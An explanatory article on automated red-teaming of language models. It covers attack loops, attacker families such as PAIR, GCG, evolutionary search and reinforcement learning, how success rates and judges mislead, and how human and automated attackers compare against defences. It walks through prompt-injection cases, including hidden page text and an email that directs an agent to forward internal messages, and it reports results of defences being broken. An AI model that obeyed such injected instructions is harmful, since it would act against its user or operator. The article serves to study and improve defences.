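# Whether automated attackers find the failures a strategic human adversary would find

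## How automated attackers work and how their success is counted

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) describes it as taking on "an adversarial mindset". AI developers apply the practice to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. At first people did all the attacking, but since 2022 developers have increasingly used automated attackers. These are programs, usually language models themselves, that write attacks on another AI system, receive the result and try again. The target is the system under attack, including any defences around it.

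A developer learns something when a target withstands an automated attacker, but it is less clear what the result implies about a person who wants something from the target, picks the moment and changes approach when blocked. Any answer has to start from what the automated attacker did and how the testers counted its successes.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two main kinds of attack on language models by whose wishes they defeat. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to do what its developer meant it to refuse. Suppose a developer has trained a film chatbot never to give away endings. The chatbot refuses a user who asks for an ending outright, but a user who gets the ending by asking for an invented story with a very similar plot has jailbroken it.

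In a prompt injection, an instruction makes the model act against its user or its operator (the business that deploys it). A direct injection is entered straight into the conversation. For example, a customer tells a bookshop's assistant, which is set up to discuss only books, to ignore the shop's rules, and it produces a pancake recipe. An indirect injection is in material that the model reads while doing something else. For example, a gardening page might contain white text on a white background telling AI assistants to end every summary with the word "pineapple". A user who asks for a summary of the page then gets one that ends with "pineapple", even though they typed nothing unusual and saw nothing odd on the page.

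The indirect kind matters most for agents, which are models that can take actions as well as write text. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) list emails, documents and code repositories among the places where attackers can hide such instructions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email with hidden instructions for an agent to forward a month of internal messages to an outsider. An attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without picking a victim, and it can work on every vulnerable agent that summarises one of those inboxes.

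### The attack loop

Automated attackers use quite different methods, but Nasr and colleagues point out that most run the same loop. The attacker proposes one or more candidate attacks, sends them to the target and collects the replies. A judge, which may be a program, a model or a person, scores each reply by how far the attack succeeded. The attacker then uses the scores to revise its candidates and tries again.

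With the gardening page, the attacker would write several versions of the hidden line, the target would summarise the page once for each version, and the judge would check the summaries for the word "pineapple". If none contained it, the attacker might keep the version that changed the summary most and write variations on it. The loop stops when an attack succeeds or the attacker has used up its query budget, the number of attempts it may make on the target. Testers usually run many such loops side by side, one for each scenario, meaning a test situation with a fixed target, harmful goal and place where the attacker may write.

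How well an attacker can revise its attempts depends on how much access it has to the target. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels. With white-box access, the attacker has the target's parameters and internal states, and can compute how a change to the input would change the output. At the middle level, it gets only the output, including the probabilities the target assigned to possible words. At the lowest level, it gets only the finished text. A stranger attacking a commercial chatbot normally has the lowest level of access, whereas the company that built the chatbot can give its own attacker full access.

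### Four families of attacker

The simplest automated attacker is an existing language model given a written prompt that describes what to aim at, with no further training. In a well-known version called PAIR, which *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) includes among the attacks it studies, an attacker model writes a request, reads the target's reply and a score, and rewrites the request. It needs only text access to the target. Such attackers are also quick to set up. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) found in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* that one-sentence prompts worked and that aiming at a new kind of failure typically took a few minutes of adjustment. But because the attacker's parameters never change, what it works out in one scenario is lost by the next unless someone copies it into the prompt.

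Evolutionary search keeps a pool of candidate attacks and repeatedly drops the ones that score badly and makes altered copies of the rest. Nasr and colleagues used a genetic algorithm in which a language model suggested the alterations, so that the copies still made sense. Evolutionary search needs only the target's replies and a score, not access to its internals, though a graded score helps more than a yes or no because the algorithm has to rank failed attacks. The team tried it on two defences against prompt injection, one that marks trusted text with special symbols and one that repeats the user's request after any untrusted material. A fixed set of known attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, while the evolutionary attacker succeeded more than 95% of the time against both.

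Reinforcement learning updates the attacker model's own parameters. The model writes an attack and receives a reward if the judge scores it well, and the training algorithm then makes similar attacks more likely. Perez and colleagues write the aim as maximising the expected value of r(x, y), where x is the attack, y is the target's reply and r is the judge's score for harm. They added a penalty for drifting too far from the attacker's original way of writing, because without it the training can collapse onto a single high-scoring attack. This method, too, can in principle work with only the target's replies and the judge's scores, but training needs so many of them that the attacker's owner must have a target it can query freely.

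A developer can give an automated attacker much more information about its target. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker trained against the company's browser agent. While reasoning about an attack, it can send a draft to a simulator, which plays out how the agent would respond and returns the agent's full reasoning and actions. The attacker revises the draft and reruns the simulation several times before committing to a final version. OpenAI does not show those reasoning traces to outsiders, so an outside attacker would have to work without them.

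The last family, gradient-based search, needs white-box access. A gradient measures how small changes to an input would change the output. Attackers of image classifiers have used gradients for years because a pixel's colour can shift by a tiny amount, but words can't be adjusted this way. The best-known text version, GCG, therefore repeatedly replaces one token (a word or piece of a word) with another in a string attached to the request, looking for replacements that make a compliant answer more likely. The resulting string often reads as gibberish. Nasr and colleagues report that the search usually takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, for a string of 20 tokens. They consider gradient attacks on text still unreliable, although theirs succeeded 96% of the time against one defence, where their reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded 98% of the time. An outsider can run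 such a search only on a model whose parameters are public, and then try the resulting string on the closed model, where it may not work. This is called a transfer attack.

### From an experiment to routine use

Perez and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind, published the first of these systems in February 2022. They attacked a chatbot built on Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. A second copy of Gopher wrote questions to open a conversation, and a smaller model, trained to recognise offensive language, judged the replies. With prompting alone, the attacker wrote half a million questions, of which 18,444 (3.7%) drew offensive replies. After the attacker was trained with reinforcement learning, the rate rose above 40%, but its questions became less varied.

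Human testers remained central. In September 2022, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues released 38,961 attacks from Anthropic's red-teaming effort for others to study, in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. The automated attacks GCG and PAIR followed in 2023. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* reported that automated attackers still tended either to repeat known strategies or to come up with new ones that failed.

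By the end of 2025, the large laboratories were using automated attackers as a regular part of production. OpenAI's post on its browser agent describes a repeating cycle: the attacker finds a new class of attack, and the company trains the agent against it and releases the updated agent to users. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that the company has trained every production model since GPT‑5.3 with a series of such attackers, the latest of which is GPT‑Red. Anthropic's system card, published in September 2026, includes results from Shade, an attacker made by the security company Gray Swan that combines search, reinforcement learning and insights from human testers.

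### What a success rate counts

The usual measure of automated attacks is the attack success rate, a term that covers at least three quantities. The rate per attempt is the number of successful attempts divided by the number of attempts. The rate per scenario is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. The rate within k attempts is the share of scenarios in which at least one of the first k attempts succeeded. It is a one-shot rate when k is one, and it equals the rate per scenario when k is the whole query budget.

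Success rates for one attempt and for k attempts can differ greatly even when k is modest. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For an attack that succeeds 1% of the time, the chance that 500 attempts all fail is 0.99^500, or about 0.007, so the attacker succeeds at least once with probability 99.3%. A developer could truthfully report that this target resists 99% of attacks, even though an attacker who can make 500 attempts will almost certainly break it.

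Some published comparisons have given one attack many more tries than another. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, re-examined a study that had credited a new jailbreaking method with an 89% success rate, against 31% for GCG. The new method had 392 responses to choose from for each harmful request, while GCG had only one. They also tested Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the models that had looked safest in an earlier evaluation of 17 jailbreaks, by sending it each harmful request unaltered 50 times, with the randomness of its replies turned up. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. The best purpose-built jailbreak had scored 88% in the earlier evaluation, under a slightly different judge. Much of the attacks' apparent skill probably came from the number of tries.

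Testers usually can't measure the success rate per attempt and compute the rest from the formula, because attempts are rarely independent in the way the formula requires. The main reason is that scenarios differ. For example, if attempts succeed 1% of the time on each of 100 scenarios, then 500 attempts on each will break about 99 of them. But if attempts always succeed on one scenario and never on the other 99, the overall success rate is still 1%, and 500 attempts on each will break only one.

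Anthropic's system card reports both rates for the same test, which shows how far real results differ from the formula. Shade made 200 attempts on each of 40 coding scenarios, after Gray Swan trained it on those scenarios against earlier Claude models. The figures below are for models that reason before answering, without the extra detectors that Anthropic adds in its products. The last column applies the formula to the rate per attempt.

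| Target | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken, of 40 | Scenarios the formula predicts, of 40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 | 18 |

Thirteen of the 40 scenarios survived all 200 attempts on Opus 5, where the formula predicts less than one. The choice between the two rates also affects how the models compare. The rate per attempt is more than two thirds lower on Opus 5 than on Fable 5.1, but only four more scenarios survived.

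The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results for an older model on a Gray Swan benchmark. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If attempts were independent, the success rate would be about 38% with ten and about 99% with a hundred. The gap widens because, after many attempts, attackers have already succeeded in the easy scenarios and only the hard ones remain.

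Differences between scenarios always make the formula overstate how often the target fails. Learning has the opposite effect, because an attacker that revises its attempts should do better on its fiftieth try than on its first. A rate measured on first tries can therefore understate what a persistent attacker will achieve. The target's settings also matter. When Chouldechova and colleagues made the target's replies more random, the one-shot rate mostly stayed near 20%, but the rate within 49 attempts rose because requests that had almost never worked now worked occasionally. For most purposes, evaluators need to measure success at the number of attempts they care about.

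The choice of attacker can matter more than the choice of rate. Shade succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 31 of 40 scenarios. On a benchmark of 1,804 attacks that Gray Swan selected from its public competitions, attacks succeeded against the same model only 1.0% of the time within 15 attempts. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the tests covered different tasks and gave the attacker different budgets. But the attackers also differed, since the benchmark replayed attacks that people had written for other models, while Shade had practised on the scenarios in the test. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give false reassurance. It also calls the Shade test deliberately permissive, because a real attacker seldom knows the deployment in advance and risks detection with every try.

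### The judge

Each of these rates depends on how a person or program judges which attempts succeeded. Sometimes this is easy. For example, Perez and colleagues mention a short program that checks whether a reply contains a social security number. Judging whether a reply gives real help with something harmful requires interpretation, and with thousands of replies to read, testers usually use another language model to do it.

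Judges sometimes miss real failures and sometimes flag harmless replies, and Chouldechova and colleagues show how both errors affect the reported success rate. If a target truly fails with probability α, the reported rate will on average be α times the share of real failures the judge catches, plus (1 − α) times the share of harmless replies it wrongly flags. In their example, two targets each fail half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. Yet the reported success rate is 60% for the first target and 46% for the second, because the judge makes more false alarms than misses on the first and more misses than false alarms on the second. Anyone comparing these rates would wrongly conclude that the second target was safer.

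The chance of at least one false alarm grows with the number of attempts, just as the chance of a real success does. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in a hundred and its errors are independent, it has a 99.3% chance of reporting at least one "success" in 500 attempts, even if the target never fails.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* suggests that this is a practical problem. It compared four automated judges with human labels on 6,642 replies that several kinds of attack had drawn from four open models, and found that the judges were on average little better than chance. Agreement among the judges did not guarantee accuracy, since on some requests they were nearly unanimous and wrong. The human labellers saw only replies that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, so the sample lacked the plain refusals that make up most of any test and that any judge can recognise. The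 near-chance accuracy therefore applies only to doubtful cases, but these matter because the replies a first judge flags are the ones that get reported as successes. In one comparison, the attack with the highest raw success rate, which sends up to 10,000 slightly scrambled copies of a request, had the lowest rate after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

The judge's errors affect the search as well as the final count, because the attacker uses the judge's scores to decide what to try next. The attacker can drift towards replies that only look harmful to the judge. It can also abandon a promising line of attack because the judge wrongly scored its results as safe. Perez and colleagues consider such misses the worse kind of error, since they can hide a whole type of failure. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand to make sure none exploited the scoring, which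 deals with false alarms. Misses are much harder to catch because they are among the many thousands of replies the judge marked as safe, too many for anyone to read.

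## What makes an adversary strategic

In the tests described so far, a tester chose the harmful goal, the target and the query budget. People who attack AI systems for their own ends make those decisions themselves and can change them during the attack.

A strategic adversary is a person or organisation that gains from a successful attack, chooses its goal and target, learns how the defence works, weighs the gain against the resources and risk involved, and shares or withholds what it finds depending on its interests.

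Government security guidance already assumes strategic attackers. The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, from the US standards agency NIST, bases the likelihood of a hostile attack on the attacker's intent, capability and targeting. It also describes "threat shifting", in which attackers who notice a safeguard may wait, pick a less protected target, put in more resources or change their method. An automated attacker with a fixed target and query budget can only change its method.

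Which failures matter depends on what the attacker stands to gain. Someone defrauding a shop through its AI assistant wants refunds, and gains nothing by making the assistant swear. The choice of target also matters, because a success rate is an average over scenarios, and an attacker who picks the scenario where the system is weakest can succeed more often than the average suggests.

Cost can make a strategic adversary less dangerous than an automated attacker. An attempt that costs c (counting the risk of arrest) and brings in G with probability p is worth making only when pG is greater than c. A 1% chance of $1,000 justifies spending up to $10 on an attempt. A defence that raises the cost above that can stop someone who is after money, even if a long enough automated attack would break it. Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024), in *Adversaries With Incentives*, point out that fear of detection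 can also lead an adversary to choose milder attacks, which are harder to notice.

A successful attack often takes little effort to repeat, so an adversary can gain by keeping the flaw secret, whereas a tester reports it so that the developer can fix it. In *Why Information Security is Hard*, the security engineer Ross Anderson imagines the head of a US intelligence agency whose staff have found a flaw in Windows. Reporting it to Microsoft would protect 250 million Americans, but keeping quiet would let the agency operate against 400 million Europeans and 100 million Japanese.

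Sharing can help attackers too, because a criminal who reads about a method can use it without having to develop it. Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023), in *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, interviewed 28 people who were attacking language models in the weeks after ChatGPT's release. They mostly did it out of curiosity, for fun or from concern about harm, and they shared their methods openly. All of them denied malicious intent, though few people with such intent would admit it in an interview.

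### Adaptive attackers

An attacker can adapt to a defence without being strategic. Nasr and colleagues call an attacker adaptive if it changes its strategy to counter the defence's design and uses considerable resources to do so. One defence they tested, MELON, runs an agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, and flags any action the agent takes in both runs. Against one model with this defence, their evolutionary attacker succeeded 76% of the time without information about MELON, and 95% of the time when given a description of how it works. But the attacker couldn't swap its assigned goal for an easier one, or target a different company that lacked the defence.

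Ehrenberg and colleagues draw a related distinction mathematically, for programs that classify images. An attacker may alter an image x by some change δ from a permitted set Δ. The classifier f then outputs the label f(x + δ), while the correct label is y. A strategic opponent picks the change that maximises its own gain, u:

δ* = argmax over δ in Δ of u(y, f(x + δ))

The usual adversary in machine-learning research is the special case in which all wrong labels are equally valuable, each worth 1, and the right label is worth 0. Someone who tampers with road signs to disrupt traffic gains more from making a car read "stop" as "yield" than from making it read "no left turn" as "right turn only".

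In this setting, strategic opponents do less damage than an adversary that gains from any error. A classifier trained against worst-case attacks sorted small photographs into ten categories. It labelled 45.5% of them correctly against the adversary that gained from any error, and 69.9% on average against opponents who each gained from only one wrong label per category. If both kinds of opponent must choose from the same permitted changes, a system that withstands the worst case will also withstand the strategic opponent. Tests of language models offer no such guarantee, because an attacker can write almost anything and no known search reliably finds the best attack.

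### Seven kinds of attacker

The table below compares typical attackers on the five properties. The entry for crowdworkers is based on Ganguli and colleagues, who recruited 324 workers and paid most of them $7.50 to $9.50 per set of five conversations, whether or not the attacks worked. Some workers reused one template with different words filled in, which let them earn money faster but gave the developer poor data.

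*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company works with outside experts. OpenAI staff generally set the first priorities, and the experts then test the model, sometimes however they choose, and document what they find. The contest entry draws on the competition that Nasr and colleagues ran, where entrants attacked set challenges without knowing whether a defence was present. Bounty hunters are people who report flaws to a company for payment.

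| Attacker | Gains from success | Chooses goal and target | Learns the defence | Weighs cost against gain | Keeps or shares finds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paid crowdworkers | No, same pay either way | Topic only | A little, from replies | Effort against pay per task | Developer keeps them |
| Contracted experts | Usually a fee, not a share of the gain | Within the developer's priorities | Often has a briefing | Within the agreed time | Report to the developer |
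| Contest participants | Prize or ranking | Among set challenges | From replies | Effort against prize | Organisers see every entry |
| Bounty hunters | Payment for a valid report | Within the bounty's rules | Yes | Effort against payment | Report, if the bounty is worth it |
| Criminals | Money, data or access | Yes | Yes, if worth the cost | Yes, including risk of arrest | Keep, sell or swap |
| Prompted models | No | No, the operator does | Within one scenario | No, stop when the budget ends | Operator keeps the record |
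| Trained attacker models | Reward during training | No, the owner does | Yes, for targets in training | Only if the reward includes a cost | Owner keeps the model |

Bug bounty hunters come closest to criminals, since both earn money only when an attack works. But the company decides which flaws earn a bounty, and it may leave out the ones a criminal would find most profitable. Bounty hunters must also follow rules that may forbid attacks on real customers or staff.

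### A person with an automated attacker

The table lists people and machines separately, but a criminal can run an automated attacker. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) studied 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 hacking challenges hosted by the security company Dreadnode. In 187 of the 347 cases (54%) where a user automated attacks on a challenge, the same user also attacked it by hand. Some users switched between manual and automated attacks within a session, apparently reading the results of one automated run before launching the next.

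Users solved 69.5% of the challenges on which they used automation, compared with 47.6% of those they attacked only by hand. This difference doesn't show how much automation helped, because users chose their own methods, and those who can write a script are probably more skilled and more persistent. The researchers also labelled sessions of ten or fewer requests as manual, so people who gave up after a few tries lowered the manual figure. Users who combined the two methods did worse (63.1%) than those who only automated (76.9%), perhaps because people add a second method when the first isn't working.

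A person and the tool they use count together as one strategic adversary. The person has the motive and decides which system to attack, when to stop and what to do with a successful attack. The tool lets them make thousands of attempts with little effort, which lowers c in the cost formula and makes even attacks that are unlikely to succeed worth trying. A developer's automated attacker therefore has to stand in for a person who may have a similar attacker and can redirect it when it gets stuck.

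### Why the higher count doesn't settle the question

Suppose testers prepare 100 scenarios. An automated attacker breaks 80 of them, and a person breaks 15, including four that the automated attacker missed. The developer then repairs the 80 scenarios that the automated attacker broke, and each repair works perfectly but only for its own scenario. The automated attacker's known attacks now all fail, but the person can still break four scenarios.

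The person's success rate across all 100 scenarios has fallen from 15% to 4%, but a person who knows which four scenarios still work will attack only those and can expect to succeed. Even one of the four may be enough if it lets the attacker issue refunds.

The machine's higher count is still a good reason to use it. If the developer had repaired only the person's 15 scenarios, 69 of the machine's would remain. But to tell whether the machine found what the person would find, the developer also needs to know how much the two sets overlap.

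The person doesn't need any special talent to break a few scenarios that the machine missed. The machine failed to break 20% of the scenarios, so 15 scenarios broken at random would include an average of three that it missed, close to the four in the example.

Anderson makes a similar argument about ordinary software. Suppose a large program has a million bugs, and each takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year will find about one bug. A defender who tests for 10 million hours a year will find about 10,000 (Anderson writes 100,000, but his own figures give a tenth of that). The chance that the defender's bugs include the attacker's is only about 1%.

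This calculation assumes that people come across bugs at random and that each bug needs its own fix. Anderson notes that one fix sometimes removes a whole class of bugs, as when a new compiler (which turns source code into a runnable program) prevents a common type of memory error. Repairs to an AI system may generalise in the same way. Repairs made in response to the machine's 80 attacks may also stop some of the person's four remaining attacks if they are similar, but may do nothing if they are of a different kind.

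### The inference and its four premises

A developer whose target has withstood an automated attack would like to reason: "The automated attacker failed, so a strategic person would fail." This inference depends on four premises:

- **Reach:** the attacker can produce the kinds of attack a person would.
- **Aim:** its reward matches what a person wants.
- **Adaptation:** it keeps up with a changing defence.
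- **Effort:** it has searched hard enough for its failure to be informative.

The premises correspond to parts of the formula for a strategic opponent. Reach concerns the set Δ of available attacks, aim concerns the gain u, and adaptation concerns the system f, which changes over time. Effort concerns whether the search has come close to the maximum. The conclusion can be true even if a premise is false, since the person may decide that the attack isn't worthwhile, but in that case the failed automated attack does not show that the target is safe.

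A large set of attacks can still leave out whole kinds of attack. Ganguli and colleagues saw no requests for harmful code among their crowdworkers' thousands of attacks, although the models' training data included Python. When the researchers informally attacked the models themselves, they had success asking the model to play a malevolent character, a kind of attack that was also missing from the data. If hundreds of people can miss a whole kind of attack, a single attacker model may too.

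An attacker can be very good at its task and still look for the wrong failures. Perez and colleagues rewarded their attacker for drawing offensive replies, so a chatbot that withstood it might still give away a customer's address. A partial mismatch between the assumed and actual goals may be tolerable. Ehrenberg and colleagues trained image classifiers on a wrong guess about the opponent's goals and found that this added risk, but that the risk was often manageable. However, an image classifier can go wrong in far fewer ways than an agent with access to someone's email and bank account.

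Adaptation matters because developers keep changing their systems. Ahmad and colleagues warn that findings from a single round of red teaming may no longer hold after an update. A strategic adversary attacks whichever version is in use and can wait for an update that introduces a new weakness. An attacker model trained only against an earlier version may keep trying attacks that no longer work and miss the new weakness.

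On effort, Nasr and colleagues write that the most a test can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken". When they ran their reinforcement-learning attacker against a defence called Data Sentinel, its early attempts all scored badly. Midway through training it found a few attacks that partly worked, and it quickly refined them into one that beat the defence. A tester who had stopped before then would have recorded that the defence held.

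Giving an automated attacker more queries does not always make its attacks better, though. The team's evolutionary attacker had a budget of 800 queries per scenario but usually stopped improving after 100 to 200, and its results varied widely from run to run. A tester with queries to spare would probably learn more from several separate runs than from one long one.

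## Human and automated attackers on the same tasks

Researchers can test two of these premises, reach and effort, by having people and automated attackers attack the same targets and comparing what each side breaks. In comparisons published through 2025, people often broke more, though OpenAI has since reported that its automated attacker GPT‑Red broke more than people did. The two sides rarely worked under the same conditions, which may explain part of each gap.

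In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), Li, Han and colleagues gave experienced red teamers and six automated attacks the same 240 harmful requests. Up to three people tried each request in turn, with 30 minutes each. Against Circuit Breakers, a defence that alters a model's internal activity to stop it producing harmful content, people succeeded on 51.7% of the requests and the six automated attacks together on 8.3%. But people could hold a conversation, and about 92% of their successes took more than one message, while the automated attacks were limited to one. The team warned against a one-to-one comparison. A year later, the reinforcement-learning attacker built by Nasr and colleagues beat Circuit Breakers in every case, so the earlier gap can't have been a fixed limit of automation.

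### Twelve published defences

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions published their study of 12 defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. They attacked each defence with the automated method they thought most likely to work. Except in the case of Data Sentinel, the table gives the share of test cases that the attacker broke.

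| Defence | What it does | Automated attacker | Result | People attacked it too |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text with special symbols | Search | Over 95% | Yes |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Search | Over 95% | Yes |
| RPO | Adds a protective instruction, tuned on known attacks | Reinforcement learning | 98% | No |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to resist jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning | 100% | No |
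| StruQ | Trains the model on sample injections | Reinforcement learning | 100% | No |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on sample injections | Search | 96% | Yes |
| Protect AI | Filters out suspicious text | Search | About 90% | Yes |
| PromptGuard | Filters out suspicious text | Search | 94% | Yes |
| Model Armor | Filters out suspicious text | Search | About 90% | Yes |
| PIGuard | Filters out suspicious text | Search | 71% | Yes |
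| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text distracts a model from a secret task | Reinforcement learning | Over 80% | No |
| MELON | Reruns the agent with a different request | Search | 76% to 95% | Yes |

For Data Sentinel, the figure measures how accurately the model did the attacker's task instead of the user's. Its accuracy was about the same as that of a model with no defence.

The target's underlying model often mattered more than the defence. When the target used GPT‑5 Mini, a fixed, well-known attack never worked, with or without a defence. The search attacker broke 75% of scenarios with no defence and between 47% and 81% with one.

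The last column shows that people attacked the same eight defences as the search attacker but none of the four that the reinforcement-learning attacker faced. The study therefore compares people with only one of its two main automated attackers. The reinforcement-learning attacker, which was left out of that comparison, had far more chances per test case, with 32 sessions of five attempts each and training in between, whereas the search attacker ran once per scenario.

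### A contest against a single search

More than 500 people entered the contest, which had 40 challenges. In each, an AI agent carried out an everyday task, such as handling someone's email or travel plans, and the entrant wrote text that the agent would come across while working. The entrant watched the agent's reasoning and actions live, and a program checked whether the agent had done what the entrant wanted. Entrants beat every challenge. They made 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON.

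Most submissions failed. Against MELON, between 0.0% and 2.4% succeeded, depending on the model, under a stricter rule that also required the agent to finish the user's task. Against one version of Gemini, 12.8% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 32.5% with the Protect AI filter in place. A filter is unlikely to make a model easier to attack, so the entrants, or how much practice they had, probably differed between the two challenges. Entrants could also earn more by shortening an attack that already worked, which adds easy successes to the count. For these reasons, a crowd's success rate per attempt is a poor measure of a defence.

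At least one person broke each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attacker tried. The search attacker broke 20 of them (69%) with a query budget of 800.

This compares a crowd with one run of one program, and a crowd can break a scenario that nearly all its members would fail to break. If 300 people each have an independent 1% chance of breaking a scenario, at least one of them will succeed about 95% of the time. The query counts have the same problem, because Nasr and colleagues count a scenario as broken by the crowd at a given budget if any participant broke it within that budget. At a budget of 50 queries, 300 participants could have made up to 15,000 attempts in total.

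The search attacker might also have done better with fresh starts, because it had usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. In *AIRTBench*, Dawson, Mulla and colleagues (2025) gave language models ten runs at each of 70 hacking challenges. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded in 46.9% of its runs but solved 61.4% of the challenges at least once, so repeated runs solved about a quarter of the challenges that a typical run missed. If fresh starts recovered the same share of the search attacker's misses, its total would rise from 20 scenarios to 22 or 23. This is only a guess, because the tasks and attackers differ, but it suggests that ten runs would have narrowed the gap without closing it.

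Comparing the search attacker with individual people removes the humans' advantage of numbers. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them broke 75%, about two scenarios more than the search attacker's 69%, and the other two broke fewer than it did. A difference of two scenarios is too small to show which attacker is better. If the 29 were a random sample of possible scenarios, the search attacker's result would be compatible with a true rate from about 51% to 83%. The individuals' effort also varied from scenario to scenario, and the three were a self-selected group willing to try every scenario.

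Other differences favoured the search attacker. It received the filters' verdicts and confidence scores after each attempt, which showed how close it was to getting past them, while the human entrants weren't told about the defences. People broke all the scenarios despite having less information, which is probably the strongest evidence in their favour.

The nine missed scenarios are clear evidence against the effort premise, because each had a working attack that the search failed to find. They are much weaker evidence about reach, because Nasr and colleagues do not report what kinds of attack people used on those nine. The winning attacks may have been of a kind that the search attacker could also produce. Its attempts included disguises, encodings, unusual formats and several languages, but at a glance the team noticed no strategy that was new to the literature or the internet.

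### People who wrote their own automation

Mulla and colleagues studied Crucible, Dreadnode's platform for hacking challenges, and found success rates of 69.5% for automated approaches and 47.6% for manual ones. Users chose whether to automate, so the gap may partly reflect differences in their skill and persistence.

The number of attempts could explain much of the difference. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, while manual sessions averaged eight. Across the study, about 2% of attempts succeeded. If every attempt had that chance, eight attempts would produce a success about 15% of the time, and 472 attempts almost always would. The real gap was much smaller, partly because the challenges varied in difficulty and almost no one solved the hardest ones. On one of these, 311 people made 55,201 attempts, and 14 of them solved it.

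The researchers also used volume to classify sessions, labelling any with more than 1,000 requests as automated. For less obvious cases, they used a trained classifier and two language models, and counted a session as automated if either model labelled it that way. They acknowledge that this probably put some manual sessions in the automated group. These could include sessions in which a person typed steadily for hours, and such persistence is itself likely to lead to success.

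Successful manual attacks were usually quicker than automated ones, with a median of 1.5 minutes from first attempt to solution against 11.6 minutes. Mulla and colleagues point out a selection effect behind this, since someone who solves a challenge in two minutes has no reason to write a script for it. The comparison can also reverse when means are used instead of medians. On one challenge, where the user had to extract a secret from a chatbot, the median was 3.9 minutes by hand and 25.8 minutes with automation, but the mean was 321 hours by hand and 0.6 hours with automation. The manual mean was so high because the recorded time included the weeks that passed when people gave up and later came back.

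In one attack from the study, a person obtained a secret on the twelfth try by presenting the request as a riddle game. In another, a script sent 614 variations of a request to a chatbot that guarded a database table, and only the last one worked. A person would probably have given up long before then. But a person chose the challenge and started the script, so it is hard to credit the success to the script alone.

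Dawson and colleagues tested 12 language models on Crucible challenges without human help, giving them the same description and sample code that human users receive. People had solved every challenge in the side-by-side results, including five that no model solved. Four of these five are weak evidence of a human advantage, because Dreadnode replaced the language model behind them in late March 2025. One of the attacking models dates from May, so the models probably faced a newer target than most of the people had.

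The fifth, in which a chatbot protects information it was told to keep secret, used the same model throughout. Of the 444 people who tried it, 99 succeeded (22%). All 20 runs by the two strongest models failed. This would happen less than 1% of the time if each run had the same 22% chance of success, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. The models may have shared a blind spot, which would be a failure of reach, or the limit of 100 steps per run may have stopped them too early. These models are also more than a year old, and current ones may solve it easily.

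All 11 users who solved the database challenge, one of the four with a changed target, had used automation at some point. No user who worked only by hand solved it, and neither did any model working alone. This is weak evidence, because there were only 26 users and the models faced a newer target, but it fits the view that the adversary to worry about is a person with a tool.

### Seven experts and two automated attackers

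*Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, September 2026) comes closer to showing what human and automated attackers each add. It tests a defence against prompt injection that turns untrusted text into an image of that text before the model reads it. Models can read such images well, but they are less likely to follow instructions in them. When the team gave six models two conflicting instructions, one as text and one as an image, the models were between two and 300 times as likely to follow the text.

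Seven experts spent 144 hours attacking four models on simulated banking tasks, with and without the defence, at a cost of about $20,000. They could see the agent's responses and actions. They submitted 2,894 attack strategies, of which 386 worked at least once.

The team also ran two automated attackers. One used reinforcement learning to train a small language model to write endings of up to 30 tokens for a fixed attack. The other used language-model agents to write, test and revise whole attacks. The team then tested every model on all the attacks that people and machines had found, and counted a scenario as broken if any attack succeeded.

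The results for people alone and for everyone together make it possible to work out what automation added. The table gives numbers of scenarios out of 42. (The paper says that the combined results cover 45 scenarios, but for these four models its percentages correspond to whole numbers only out of 42.)

| Target | Broken by people, as text | Added by automation | Broken by people, as image | Added by automation |
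| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT‑5.4 mini | 20 | 15 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT‑5.5 | 8 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 6 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

On GPT‑5.4 mini without the defence, the human experts missed 15 of the 35 scenarios that either they or the automated attackers broke, so a developer who relied only on the experts would have missed over 40% of the known weaknesses. This is direct evidence that automated attackers can find failures that skilled people miss. The contest could not provide such evidence because its hundreds of human entrants broke everything.

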